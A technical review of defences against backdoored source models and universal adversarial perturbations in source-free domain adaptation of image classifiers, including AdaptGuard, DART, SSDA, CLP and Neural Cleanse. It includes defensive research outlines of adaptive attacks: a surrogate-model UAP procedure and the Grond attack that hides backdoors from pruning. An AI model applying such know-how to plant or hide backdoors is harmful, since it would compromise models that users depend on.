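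Adversarial training can change weights that training on clean pictures does not. In the linear example, the source model had weights (1, 5), and clean pictures gave the second weight no gradient. If an attacker can change each feature of the clean picture (−2, 0), which is not a backpack, by up to 0.1, the worst change gives (−1.9, 0.1) and raises the score from −2 to −1.4. The second weight now gets a gradient that shrinks it, though only a nineteenth as large as the first weight's. Adversarial training could therefore weaken a planted response, but slowly if the allowed change is much smaller than the trigger.

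AdaptGuard trains on images whose pixel values are changed by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, while the UAPs it has to withstand change them by up to 10. Even at the smaller size, perturbations computed for individual images did far more damage to undefended SHOT models than the UAP did, so the mismatch matters less than it seems to.

### Replacing the missing labels

PGD needs the true label y to compute the loss, and the firm has none. AdaptGuard uses a pseudo-label ŷ instead. It then divides the distillation loss equally between the original picture and the altered one:

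L = ½ D_KL(t ‖ f(x)) + ½ D_KL(t ‖ f(x + δ))

Here t is the moving-average target from the distillation step. The student must produce nearly the same output for both versions of the image.

On OfficeHome, the source models classify only 59.4% of the target pictures correctly, so about 40% of the first pseudo-labels are wrong. A wrong pseudo-label can send the PGD step in the wrong direction. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to each class's raw score is the student's probability for that class, minus 1 for the labelled class. Suppose again that the picture shows a mug:

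| | Backpack | Mug | Stapler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gradient if the pseudo-label is "mug" | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gradient if the pseudo-label is "backpack" | −0.80 | +0.70 | +0.10 |

PGD is meant to search for pixel changes that hide the mug, and it does so when the pseudo-label is correct. When the pseudo-label is wrong, it searches for changes that make the picture look more like a mug to the student. If the target also favours "backpack", the student then learns to answer "backpack" for a picture with even stronger signs of a mug.

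Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, argue that wrong pseudo-labels do little harm when used only to generate perturbed images, since the aim is to produce wrong answers anyway. That seems too optimistic for cases like the mug, where the perturbation moves the image towards the right answer. But they are probably right that a wrong training target does more harm than a perturbation in the wrong direction.

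### The growing radius

AdaptGuard limits the harm from early errors by increasing the allowed change, or radius, in proportion to the epoch e:

ε(e) = (4/255) · (e/50)

| Epoch | Radius | Largest change on the 0–255 scale | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The altered picture is the original, so this is plain distillation |
| 25 | 2/255 | 2 | The student trains on mild perturbations |
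| 50 | 4/255 | 4 | Perturbations reach full strength |

The source model's pseudo-labels are worst at the start of adaptation, when a large perturbation radius would do the most harm. *ElimPCL* (2025), which studies source-free adaptation without an attacker, also reports that these pseudo-labels are extremely unreliable for hard images before adaptation, and that using those images too early misleads training.

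With one target update per epoch, the source model's original predictions contribute almost nothing to the targets by epoch 10, when the radius is only 0.8 on the 0–255 scale. Nearly all of the adversarial training at larger radii would therefore rely on the student's own earlier predictions.

This resembles a known weakness of ARTUDA, an earlier method that makes pseudo-labels with the model it is training. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025) point out in *TAROT* that a model often loses accuracy on clean images as it becomes more robust, so its pseudo-labels get worse during training, especially with a large perturbation radius. AdaptGuard's small radius and gradually changing targets should help, but they don't remove the feedback between the model and its pseudo-labels.

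### What the adversarial examples add

The adversarial examples provide most of AdaptGuard's protection against UAPs. On OfficeHome, AdaptGuard raised the accuracy of SHOT models under the UAP from 44.9% to 67.8%. Distillation alone lowered this accuracy by four points on the one OfficeHome task in the ablation, so it is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain.

The effect on backdoors is mixed. In the firm's case, the adversarial examples add about five points to accuracy under Blended. In adaptation from paintings to real photographs on DomainNet126, they lower it from 64.4% to 61.1%.

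A loss of three points on one task could be chance, but there are reasons to expect some losses. Blending in a cartoon at 30% can change a pixel by 45 steps or more, far outside a radius of 4, and distillation has already removed most of the planted response. The student may therefore lose accuracy on ordinary pictures, as is usual with adversarial training, and gain little from the training. This would fit Gu and colleagues' expectation that backdoors would remain a problem even after adversarial inputs were solved.

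A small user can handle the extra computation. If the firm's distillation takes about 650 updates, running seven PGD steps per update adds roughly 4,500 gradient computations.

### Adversarial training during adaptation

A user could also skip distillation and add adversarial training directly to SHOT or NRC. Sheng and colleagues tried this with PGD and with TRADES, a method that separates accuracy from robustness. With true labels, TRADES minimises

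E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β max_x̂ D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̂)) ]

where x̂ is an altered version of x within the radius. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures, and the second penalises the model when its answer changes. The number β sets the balance. Only the first term uses labels, so an adaptation loss can take its place.

The table compares AdaptGuard with PGD. It gives accuracy on OfficeHome under the UAP, in per cent.

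| Adaptation method | No defence | PGD during adaptation | AdaptGuard before adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 44.9 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| NRC | 38.8 | 62.5 | 67.3 |

Without a defence, NRC scores six points below SHOT. PGD adds 23 to 24 points to both methods, so the gap stays at six points. With AdaptGuard, the two score almost the same, plausibly because both then start from the same kind of robust student instead of the provider's weights.

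For a user of SHOT who worries only about UAPs, PGD during adaptation is therefore as good as AdaptGuard and simpler. The case for AdaptGuard is stronger when backdoors are a concern, because its student never receives the provider's weights. PGD during adaptation keeps those weights, so it would have to train away any backdoor planted in them.

These results also show that robustness acquired before adaptation can survive it, because AdaptGuard uses no adversarial examples once SHOT or NRC begins.

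SHOT and NRC can be compared only on OfficeHome. On both Office and DomainNet126, AdaptGuard's UAP results for SHOT are identical to its results for NRC. Two methods with different losses would not agree to a tenth of a point on task after task, so someone probably copied one set of results over the other. These figures should be checked against the published version of the paper. Until then, they show at most how AdaptGuard did with one of the two methods.

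### An attacker who knows about the defence

Sheng and colleagues also tested AdaptGuard against image-specific perturbations, which they computed on the source model rather than the defended one. This reasonably fits their threat model, in which the provider never sees the adapted model, but it is a lenient test of robustness.

The student starts from independent weights, and in the digit experiments perturbations transferred less well between networks that don't share weights, even without adversarial training. Some of the accuracy that AdaptGuard recovers may therefore come from replacing the weights. A student trained by distillation alone and attacked with the same perturbations would be a useful control.

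The UAP results have the same limit, because Sheng and colleagues computed those patterns on the source model as well. An attacker who expects AdaptGuard could compute a new pattern on a better stand-in:

1. Collect unlabelled pictures that resemble what the user is likely to have.
2. Distil the source model into a student on these pictures, starting from public ImageNet weights and using AdaptGuard's growing radius.
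3. Adapt the student with SHOT or NRC.
4. Compute a UAP, or train a generator, on the result.

*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models* (2023) classifies such attacks as transfer-based, because the attacker trains a surrogate model locally and applies the perturbations generated on it to the victim model. A white-box attacker has access to the victim model's gradients.

The attacker would still lack the user's pictures, the random starting values of the student's last layer and the user's choice of adaptation method. The missing pictures may matter little, since Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed UAPs from unrelated photo collections, and these worked almost as well as UAPs computed from the original data. The stand-in would be less accurate if the user picked an unusual architecture for the student, but the attacker could respond by computing one pattern on several stand-ins.

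### Robust domain adaptation

Other research tries to make adapted models robust when the provider is honest. The attacker is often stronger in one respect, because they can use the adapted model's gradients. The users usually have the labelled source data, which makes training easier.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Awais, Zhou and colleagues first asked whether it helps to start from adversarially trained ImageNet weights. They had reason to doubt it, because earlier work had found that a pre-trained network stays robust only if its feature extractor is left unchanged, and domain adaptation retrains the extractor.

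They also developed robust feature adaptation (RFA), which uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks as teachers. For a batch of b pictures, the user computes how similar each pair's features are in the teacher and in the model being adapted. If G_T and G_S are the two tables of similarities, the extra loss for each layer is

L_RFA = (1/b²) ‖G_T − G_S‖²_F

which is the average squared difference between their entries. The loss needs no labels and no altered pictures.

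The table gives results for MDD, an adaptation method that uses source and target data together. It lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under PGD with pixel changes of at most 3, both in per cent. The middle column uses whichever strength of adversarial pre-training worked best.

| Benchmark | Ordinary ImageNet weights | Robust ImageNet weights | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.3 / 1.7 | 80.7 / 67.5 | 84.2 / 74.3 |
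| OfficeHome | 67.9 / 5.8 | 63.3 / 43.4 | 65.4 / 51.1 |
| VisDA-C | 72.2 / 4.0 | 67.7 / 39.5 | 72.9 / 47.7 |

Much of the robustness survived adaptation, but clean accuracy was about five to eight points lower. RFA regained part of that loss and was also more robust.

This suggests an obvious change to AdaptGuard, which is to start the student from robust ImageNet weights. *TAROT* offers some theoretical support. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the target error under attack:

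R_T^rob(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d^rob(S, T) + λ

R_S is a margin-based measure of error on clean source images, d^rob measures how far the attacked target images are from the clean source images, and λ is the smallest combined error a single model could reach on both domains. Estimating these terms from finite samples adds to the bound a term that grows with the radius and with how sharply the model's output can change near an image. Adversarial pre-training tends to reduce that sharpness, which may be why robust starting weights help.

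The same bound explains why the firm cannot directly use most of this work. *TAROT* combines pseudo-labels with domain alignment because a model trained only on its own pseudo-labels tends to reinforce its early mistakes. Aligning the domains requires the source images, which the firm never receives.

### DART

Huang and colleagues ask why ordinary adversarial training works poorly in domain adaptation. Let h be the model, x a clean target picture, x̃ its altered version and f_T the true labels. Write err(a, b) for how often a and b disagree. The triangle inequality gives

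err(h(x̃), f_T) + err(h(x), f_T) ≤ err(h(x̃), h(x)) + 2 err(h(x), f_T)

Training for robustness reduces the first term on the right by making the model give the same answer for x̃ and x. Without labels, nothing ensures that this answer is correct. The model can satisfy the constraint by changing its answer for the clean image to the wrong class it gives the altered one. Huang and colleagues call this conflict "entanglement".

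Their solution, DART (Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training), brings in a second model h*, which an ordinary adaptation method trains and which then stays frozen. The bound becomes

err(h(x̃), f_T) + err(h(x), f_T) ≤ err(h(x̃), h*(x)) + err(h(x), h*(x)) + 2 err(h*(x), f_T)

Suppose h* is wrong on 12% of clean pictures, and the student disagrees with it on 1% of clean pictures and 5% of altered ones. The student's error rates on clean and altered pictures then add up to at most 1% + 5% + 2 × 12% = 30%.

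The second bound is not always tighter than the first, since the two are the same when h* equals h, and it doesn't prove that training will succeed. It is useful in practice because both terms the student has to reduce now refer to a fixed target, which training cannot shift towards a wrong answer.

DART follows the bound closely. The student starts as a copy of the adapted model. Given either a clean image or its altered version, it learns to match the frozen model's prediction for the clean image. It also learns to match the frozen model's features on clean images. Training gives less weight to predictions the frozen model is unsure about.

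These are results with CDAN, another adaptation method that uses both data sets, again with clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack second:

| Benchmark | No defence | Adversarial training | TRADES | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.2 / 34.7 | 69.9 / 59.1 | 78.8 / 63.9 | 88.0 / 87.4 |
| OfficeHome | 68.9 / 34.5 | 57.3 / 50.1 | 62.9 / 57.7 | 66.6 / 66.6 |
| VisDA-C | 79.0 / 48.6 | 62.5 / 50.9 | 66.7 / 59.8 | 77.0 / 76.9 |

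DART's reported accuracy on attacked images is almost certainly too high. In the firm's case, DART scores 94.1% on clean images and 94.7% on attacked ones. A real worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged.

The results for undefended models also suggest that the attack was weak. CDAN keeps 34.7% accuracy on Office under an attack that may change pixel values by 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale if pixels run from 0 to 1. Awais and colleagues reduced CDAN's accuracy to 0% on the same benchmark with changes of at most 3 on that scale. One possible reason for the difference is the step size, which is half the limit, so the attack can reach only a few values for each pixel. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, lowered the undefended accuracy to 12.5%.

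Whether ordinary adversarial training fails also depends on the adaptation method. With UPA, a pseudo-label method, adversarial training on Office raised accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 74.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. DART reached 78.0% under attack with no loss of clean accuracy, a much smaller advantage over adversarial training than it had with CDAN.

### Evidence closer to the firm's case

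Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, test the same idea without source data, labels or a robust teacher. They compare two losses for a student f and a fixed teacher g. Both start with D_KL(g(x) ‖ f(x)), which makes the student copy the teacher on clean pictures, and then add a robustness term:

- TRADES-U adds β max D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̂)), so the student has to agree with itself.
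- TgRA adds β max D_KL(g(x) ‖ f(x̂)), so the student has to agree with the teacher.

With β = 1, TgRA's loss has the same form as AdaptGuard's up to a constant factor, but AdaptGuard's targets change during training. TgRA also needs no pseudo-labels to generate adversarial images, because it searches directly for perturbations that move the model's output furthest from the teacher's.

They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and used blurred, noisy and recoloured versions of the pictures as target domains. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8 and had access to the defended model. Clean accuracy again comes first:

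| Target domain | β | TRADES-U | TgRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 6 | 79.1 / 45.5 | 88.2 / 46.4 |
| No shift | 12 | 66.7 / 39.3 | 87.9 / 47.5 |
| Moderate shift | 6 | 71.7 / 36.0 | 78.2 / 40.2 |
| Moderate shift | 12 | 61.9 / 34.9 | 77.5 / 41.1 |
| Stronger shift | 6 | 56.6 / 26.7 | 64.2 / 33.2 |
| Stronger shift | 12 | 46.7 / 23.3 | 63.2 / 34.2 |

Agreement with the teacher worked better in every case, and the advantage grew when robustness had more weight. This supports AdaptGuard's choice of loss over TRADES. Whether AdaptGuard would do better if it stopped updating its targets may depend on the teacher. A frozen source model keeps making the same mistakes, which affect about 40% of the images in OfficeHome.

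The results also give a more realistic picture of how well adversarial training works against an attacker who has the defended model. Even TgRA kept only about half of its clean accuracy. AdaptGuard scored 67.8% under a UAP from the source model, which is little evidence of how it would perform in such a test.

DART suggests that one way to get a better teacher is to adapt first and add robustness afterwards. On OfficeHome, SHOT raises accuracy from 59.4% to 71.9%, so a student trained on the adapted model's labels would get far fewer wrong ones. To protect against backdoors, this student would have to start from independent weights, which DART's student does not. Nobody has yet compared the two orders against a malicious provider.

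Recent work also tries to use fewer wrong labels. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from CLIP's image encoder and uses only the target images whose pseudo-labels pass a confidence threshold, which it lowers over time. It reports average gains of 10.2% in clean accuracy and 15.8% in robustness over earlier methods on three datasets. The method also trains on clean source images, but the threshold doesn't depend on them, so a source-free user could combine the threshold with AdaptGuard's growing radius.

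## Suppressing suspect channels during adaptation

SSDA, a defence by Ahmed and colleagues, keeps most of the provider's weights, which AdaptGuard discards, and tries to weaken the channels that respond to a trigger. A channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer outputs, and each has its own set of weights. If a backdoor depends on a few channels that react unusually strongly to small changes in their input, a user might find them from the weights alone, without labels, source data or the trigger.

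### The procedure

SSDA measures a channel's sensitivity by its *spectral norm*. For a matrix A, this is the most that A can stretch any input:

σ(A) = max ‖Ax‖ / ‖x‖, over all x ≠ 0

A matrix that triples lengths in one direction and leaves them unchanged in the others has a spectral norm of 3. SSDA turns a channel into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position, so a channel with 64 inputs and a 3×3 filter becomes a 64×9 matrix. The norm of this matrix approximates the norm of the full convolution, which would take much longer to compute.

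For the firm, the steps would be:

1. Compute the spectral norm of every channel in the source model's feature extractor. For each layer, find the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms.
2. Set all the weights of a channel to zero if its norm is above μ + γs, where γ = 1. Leave the classifier alone.
3. Adapt an untouched copy of the source model with SHOT, and store its pseudo-labels after each epoch.
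4. Train the reduced model on those pseudo-labels, with a penalty on large channels.
5. Use the reduced model and discard the copy.

Suppose a layer has five channels with norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so the threshold is 1.6 and SSDA zeroes the last channel. Now suppose the provider is honest and the last norm is 1.0. The mean falls to 1.0, the standard deviation to 0.06 and the threshold to 1.06, so SSDA zeroes the channel with a norm of 1.1.

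The threshold is relative, so some channels nearly always exceed it. If the norms in a layer followed a bell curve, about 16% of the channels would be above it, with or without a backdoor. Zeroing that many channels in every layer badly damages the network, and steps 3 and 4 have to repair it. The zeroed channels stay in the network, so training on clean pictures can in principle give them new weights.

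### What the penalty really penalises

Let ŷ be the pseudo-label of a target picture x, and let W_lk be the matrix for channel k in layer l. With N convolution layers, the loss in step 4 is

L = E_x[ −log p_ŷ(x) ] + (λ/N) Σ_l Σ_k trace(W_lkᵀ W_lk)

with λ = 100. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to penalise the spectral norm itself but judged it too slow to compute at every update. They replaced it with the trace, citing a lemma that σ(A) ≤ trace(AᵀA).

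The lemma is false. The one-entry matrix 0.5 has a spectral norm of 0.5, but its trace is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The trace is the sum of the *squares* of the matrix's singular values (its stretching factors in different directions), and squaring makes numbers below 1 smaller. The correct statement is

σ(A)² ≤ trace(AᵀA)

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with three of the same authors, uses a valid bound of this kind. It bounds the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix from above by the matrix's trace, which works when no eigenvalue is negative.

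The mistake has little effect on its own, because pushing the trace down still pushes the spectral norm down. In layers with 1×1 filters, which make up about two-thirds of the convolution layers in ResNet-50, each channel's matrix has a single column, so the trace equals σ². With 3×3 filters, the trace is at most nine times σ².

A bigger problem for the explanation is that the penalty does not single out suspect channels. Trace(AᵀA) is the sum of the squared entries of A, so adding it up over every channel gives ordinary weight decay on the convolution weights, which shrinks every weight in the same proportion.

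By contrast, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, used a real spectral penalty, which penalised only the largest singular value of each layer's matrix and left the other directions mostly alone. They found that one step of a fast approximation per update was accurate enough. Using it for thousands of separate channels would take more computation, but the full decomposition that Ahmed and colleagues wanted to avoid is probably unnecessary.

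SHOT already uses weight decay, so SSDA's penalty differs mainly in strength. SHOT adds 0.001 times each weight to that weight's gradient. With λ = 100 and about 50 convolution layers, SSDA's formula adds about 4 times each weight.

### Why shrinking the weights might still help

Even very strong weight decay cannot quieten a channel directly in a network like ResNet-50, because batch normalisation follows each convolution. If w is a channel's weights and X its inputs, the normalised output is

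y = g · (Xw − mean(Xw)) / sd(Xw) + b

Halving w halves both the numerator and the denominator, so y stays the same. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that weight decay therefore does not make such a network's function any simpler. Weight decay does make the network learn faster, because when the weights halve, their gradients double, and each update changes the direction of w about four times as much. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) also attributes most of the benefit of weight decay in these networks to this higher *effective learning rate*.

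The linear example shows how this could weaken a backdoor. Suppose a channel has three weights. The first two are for features that vary independently in clean pictures, by one unit each, and the third is for a trigger feature that clean pictures never contain. Suppose an ordinary update adds 1 to the second weight.

| Stage | Weights | Trigger's effect, in standard deviations of the clean output |
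|---|---|---|
| Source model | (2, 0, 5) | 2.5 |
| After an ordinary update | (2, 1, 5) | 2.2 |
| After halving the weights | (1, 0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| After halving, then an update | (1, 2, 2.5) | 1.1 |

Halving a channel's weights has no effect by itself, but it makes the next update twice as large. Because that update also starts from smaller weights, what the channel learns from clean pictures soon outweighs what the provider put there. This would mean that SSDA's penalty makes the model overwrite its old weights faster, including any that the trigger uses. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the defence should work better when the user makes more updates, which can be checked against the published results.

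### How well SSDA works

The table gives average attack success rates (ASR), in per cent, from Ahmed and colleagues' tests, and the highest rate on any task with SSDA.

| Benchmark | Trigger | SHOT alone | SSDA | SSDA, worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | BadNets | 89.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| OfficeHome | Blended | 79.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| OfficeHome | WaNet | 94.1 | 7.7 | 39.8 |
| Office | BadNets | 83.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
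| Office | Blended | 81.9 | 9.6 | 31.7 |
| Office | WaNet | 86.7 | 29.0 | 56.0 |
| VisDA-C | BadNets | 95.8 | 6.0 | one task |
| VisDA-C | WaNet | 31.8 | 4.3 | one task |

SSDA seems to remove BadNets completely. From art to clip art, for example, ASR falls from 74.2% to 1.6%, and accuracy stays at 55.6%. The remaining ASR probably comes from pictures that really belong to the target class, which this measure counts as successes. ASR is 3.05% on all three tasks with art as the target domain, and 3.65% on both tasks with webcam pictures as the target domain. Different source models would be unlikely to give identical rates unless those were the shares of pictures that really belong to the class. On VisDA-C, 12 equal classes would give a floor of 8.3%, so neither result there is evidence of a surviving backdoor.

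WaNet is much harder to remove. According to the paper's text, its ASR is below 5% on all six OfficeHome tasks in the main table, but that table lists 14.3% from clip art to art. From product pictures to art, the ASR is 39.8%. On Office, it is still 56.0% from Amazon to digital SLR pictures and 37.0% in the firm's case, where SSDA lowers both BadNets and Blended to 3.65%.

Two other triggers also partly survive. After SSDA, Ahmed and colleagues measured ASRs of 10.5% and 19.3% for BppAttack on two OfficeHome tasks, and 10.4% and 10.9% for ISSBA. The defence worked about as well against BadNets on four other network architectures, though the ASR for Blended was still 15.3% in one case and 10.8% in another.

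WaNet's results follow the size of the target set closely. The number of updates below assumes SHOT's usual 15 epochs and batches of 64.

| Target domain | Pictures | Updates | WaNet ASR after SSDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital SLR | 498 | about 120 | 55.4–56.0 |
| Webcam | 795 | about 190 | 18.4–37.0 |
| Art | about 2,400 | about 570 | 10.3–39.8 |
| Amazon | 2,817 | about 660 | 3.4–3.8 |
| Clip art | about 4,400 | about 1,000 | 3.6–8.3 |
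| Product | about 4,400 | about 1,000 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Real world | about 4,400 | about 1,000 | 1.8–1.9 |

The overwriting explanation predicts this. Similarity between domains explains it less well, because the result for SLR pictures is almost the same whether the source is Amazon pictures or webcam pictures, which are very similar to SLR ones. A small user like the firm might therefore get more protection by training for more epochs, which would take little effort to test.

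Clean accuracy stays within half a point of SHOT's for all three triggers. It also barely changes when the source model has no backdoor (56.7% against 56.6% from art to clip art), so a user can run SSDA without first deciding whether to trust the provider. Training two models takes up to twice as long, and storing the pseudo-labels increases memory use by about 1%.

Ahmed and colleagues report only ASR for triggered pictures, so it is unclear how many of these pictures the defended model classifies correctly.

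### Which step does the work

The component ablation seems to combine results from two attacks, so it may be less clear evidence on this question than it appears. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR).

| Version | Art→Clip art | Clip art→Art |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT alone | 55.6 / 74.2 | 67.4 / 96.3 |
| Zeroing channels, then SHOT | 10.8 / 42.1 | 16.7 / 66.1 |
| Zeroing, then pseudo-labels from the untouched copy | 56.5 / 34.8 | 67.7 / 47.6 |
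| The same, with the penalty | 56.8 / 4.3 | 68.0 / 14.3 |

The top row matches the BadNets results elsewhere in the paper to two decimal places, and the bottom row matches the WaNet results. WaNet's own baseline is 93.1% and 98.9%. The third row also appears in a test of different penalty weights whose last result matches the WaNet figures, so it probably belongs to WaNet too. The paper does not make clear which attack the second row used.

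Zeroing channels is a poor defence without the later steps. The resulting model classified only 16.7% of clean art pictures correctly and still assigned 66.1% of triggered ones to the attacker's class. If the threshold had mainly selected backdoor channels, zeroing them should have reduced the attack's success rate more than the clean accuracy.

Training on the untouched copy's pseudo-labels restores the accuracy. This is a form of distillation, with the copy as teacher and the reduced model as student, which explains why SSDA's accuracy is so close to SHOT's. On four of the six Office tasks with a BadNets model, the two accuracies are identical to two decimal places. Unlike AdaptGuard, SSDA adapts the teacher before distilling from it, so the student gets better labels. But the student starts from most of the provider's weights.

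*REFINE* (2025) gives some further support for learning from a suspect model's predictions on clean images. It uses the backdoored model's pseudo-labels to train a module that alters images before they reach the model. With a CIFAR-10 model and unlabelled images from the related CINIC-10 dataset, ASR was below 1.5% and clean accuracy fell by less than three points.

SSDA has the usual limits of distillation. DAR's backdoor changes the top label of some clean images, so it could reach the student through the pseudo-labels. If someone has put triggers in the target images, as in Sheng and colleagues' attack on unlabelled data, both models will train on them.

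The penalty makes a large difference, but only in a narrow range of weights:

| λ | Art→Clip art: accuracy / ASR | Clip art→Art: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5 / 34.8 | 67.7 / 47.6 |
| 50 | 56.7 / 26.3 | 68.0 / 39.9 |
| 100 | 56.8 / 4.3 | 68.0 / 14.3 |
| 200 | 20.6 / 4.8 | 8.5 / 4.8 |

The penalty does little at 50 but ruins the model at 200. The collapse may come from a small constant that batch normalisation adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that rescaling the weights has no effect only when this constant is zero. If the weights become small enough for the constant to dominate, the channel's signal fades.

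The firm would notice a collapse like this from its predictions, but it could not tell if λ were too low, because clean accuracy is the same at λ = 0 and λ = 100. Ahmed and colleagues used 100 in all their main tests, across three benchmarks, which is some reassurance.

Two comparisons are missing: SSDA without zeroing any channels, and SHOT with only equally strong weight decay added. If either did as well as the full method, the search for suspect channels would be unnecessary. The measured drops in ASR don't depend on the lemma.

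### Pruning without data

SSDA's threshold comes from Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues presented in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022). A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. In a deep network, a channel's Lipschitz constant is at most its own spectral norm multiplied by the spectral norms of all the earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share those earlier layers, so CLP can rank them by their own norms.

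Zheng and colleagues checked whether this finds a backdoor by measuring how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to a picture. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the channels that changed most tended to have unusually high norms.

CLP removes far fewer channels than SSDA's first step, because it removes only those whose norm is three standard deviations above the mean on CIFAR-10, or five on Tiny ImageNet. It also combines each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it before computing the norm, whereas SSDA's published formula uses the convolution weights alone. Batch normalisation can make two channels with very different weights behave identically, so SSDA's ranking partly reflects differences in scale that have no effect on the model's output.

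CLP needs no images and took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its original results were excellent, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported much more mixed results in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Both groups used ResNet-18. The table shows ASR before and after CLP, in per cent.

| Test | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 → 1.4 | 99.6 → 1.9 | 99.7 → 0.6 |
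| Zheng and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 99.9 → 0.6 | 99.7 → 0.7 | 99.9 → 1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 → 49.0 | 100 → 0.5 | 99.4 → 2.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, 200 ImageNet classes | 91.0 → 64.9 | 95.6 → 23.4 | 100.0 → 99.8 |

The poisoning rate probably doesn't explain the gap for BadNets. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images, and at that rate Zheng and colleagues still reduced ASR to 6.4%. The threshold may matter more, since Zheng and colleagues found that the best value varies between architectures, from about 3 or 4 in most cases to about 9 for VGG-16.

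In source-free adaptation, Ahmed and colleagues tested CLP once, on a BadNets model they had already adapted from real-world photographs to art. CLP cut ASR from 99.6% to 15.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 74.2% to 56.5%. SSDA kept accuracy at 74.2% and lowered ASR to the 3.05% floor. The comparison gave SSDA an advantage, because the model was not trained after CLP to recover the lost accuracy. Running CLP in place of SSDA's first step, and then training on the pseudo-labels, would show whether the milder threshold is better.

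### Backdoors with ordinary channel norms

A provider who expects this kind of check can try to keep the backdoor from standing out in any channel. Xu and colleagues designed the Grond attack to do this. After CLP, its ASR was 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on the 200 ImageNet classes, with little change in clean accuracy. Two older attacks also survived CLP on CIFAR-10 with an ASR above 97%, although they were not designed to evade it. So the absence of unusual channel norms is weak evidence that a model is safe.

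Grond would probably evade SSDA's threshold too, but the rest of SSDA might still remove the backdoor. Training on pseudo-labels with a strong penalty doesn't depend on finding the right channels, so if most of SSDA's protection comes from that training, evading the threshold helps the provider little. However, Grond's ASR was still 94.3% after ordinary fine-tuning with labels, and 80.1% after a stronger version designed to reduce large weights.

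Xu and colleagues tested 17 defences, but not SSDA. Karim and colleagues cite SSDA without testing it. There seem to be no independent tests of SSDA, so the evidence for it still comes from the group that designed it, which used triggers that were not designed to resist it.

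## Checking the source model and its inputs

AdaptGuard and SSDA require extra training from the firm even if the provider is honest. Scanning the source model first and rejecting it if it has a backdoor would be simpler, but the firm can run only some scans. The standard methods need data that it lacks and miss several kinds of backdoor, and no scan can rule out a UAP.

### Reconstructing a trigger

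The best-known scan, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger a backdoor would use. It assumes that a backdoor reduces how much an image must change to be classified as the target class. Normally, images of mugs and staplers need large changes before a clean model labels them all "backpack". If "backpack" is the target class of a patch backdoor, a change no larger than the patch is enough.

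The scan describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and 1 replaces it. The scan then has three steps:

1. Pick a class t and search for the smallest mask that works, by minimising ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ Σ m over clean pictures. The scan adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in class t.
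2. Repeat the search for every other class.
3. Find the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. A class's anomaly index is its own distance from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. Flag any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2.

Suppose five classes need masks of 10, 60, 80, 100 and 120 pixels. The median is 80 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 20, so the first class has an index of 70 / 29.7 = 2.4, and the scan flags it.

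Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces, with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The slowest full scan covered 2,622 classes and took up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class. At that rate, scanning the firm's 31 classes would take less than five hours.

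### What data the standard defences need

Ahmed and colleagues list three standard defences that a source-free user cannot run in their current form. The table adds what pseudo-labels might change.

| Defence | What it does | What the firm lacks | Could pseudo-labels help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | Finds poisoned training pictures by their unusual features | Source data | No |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger, then trains the model to ignore it | Target labels | Yes for detection, partly for removal |
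| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it as a teacher | Target labels | Partly |

They could test only CLP, which needs no data.

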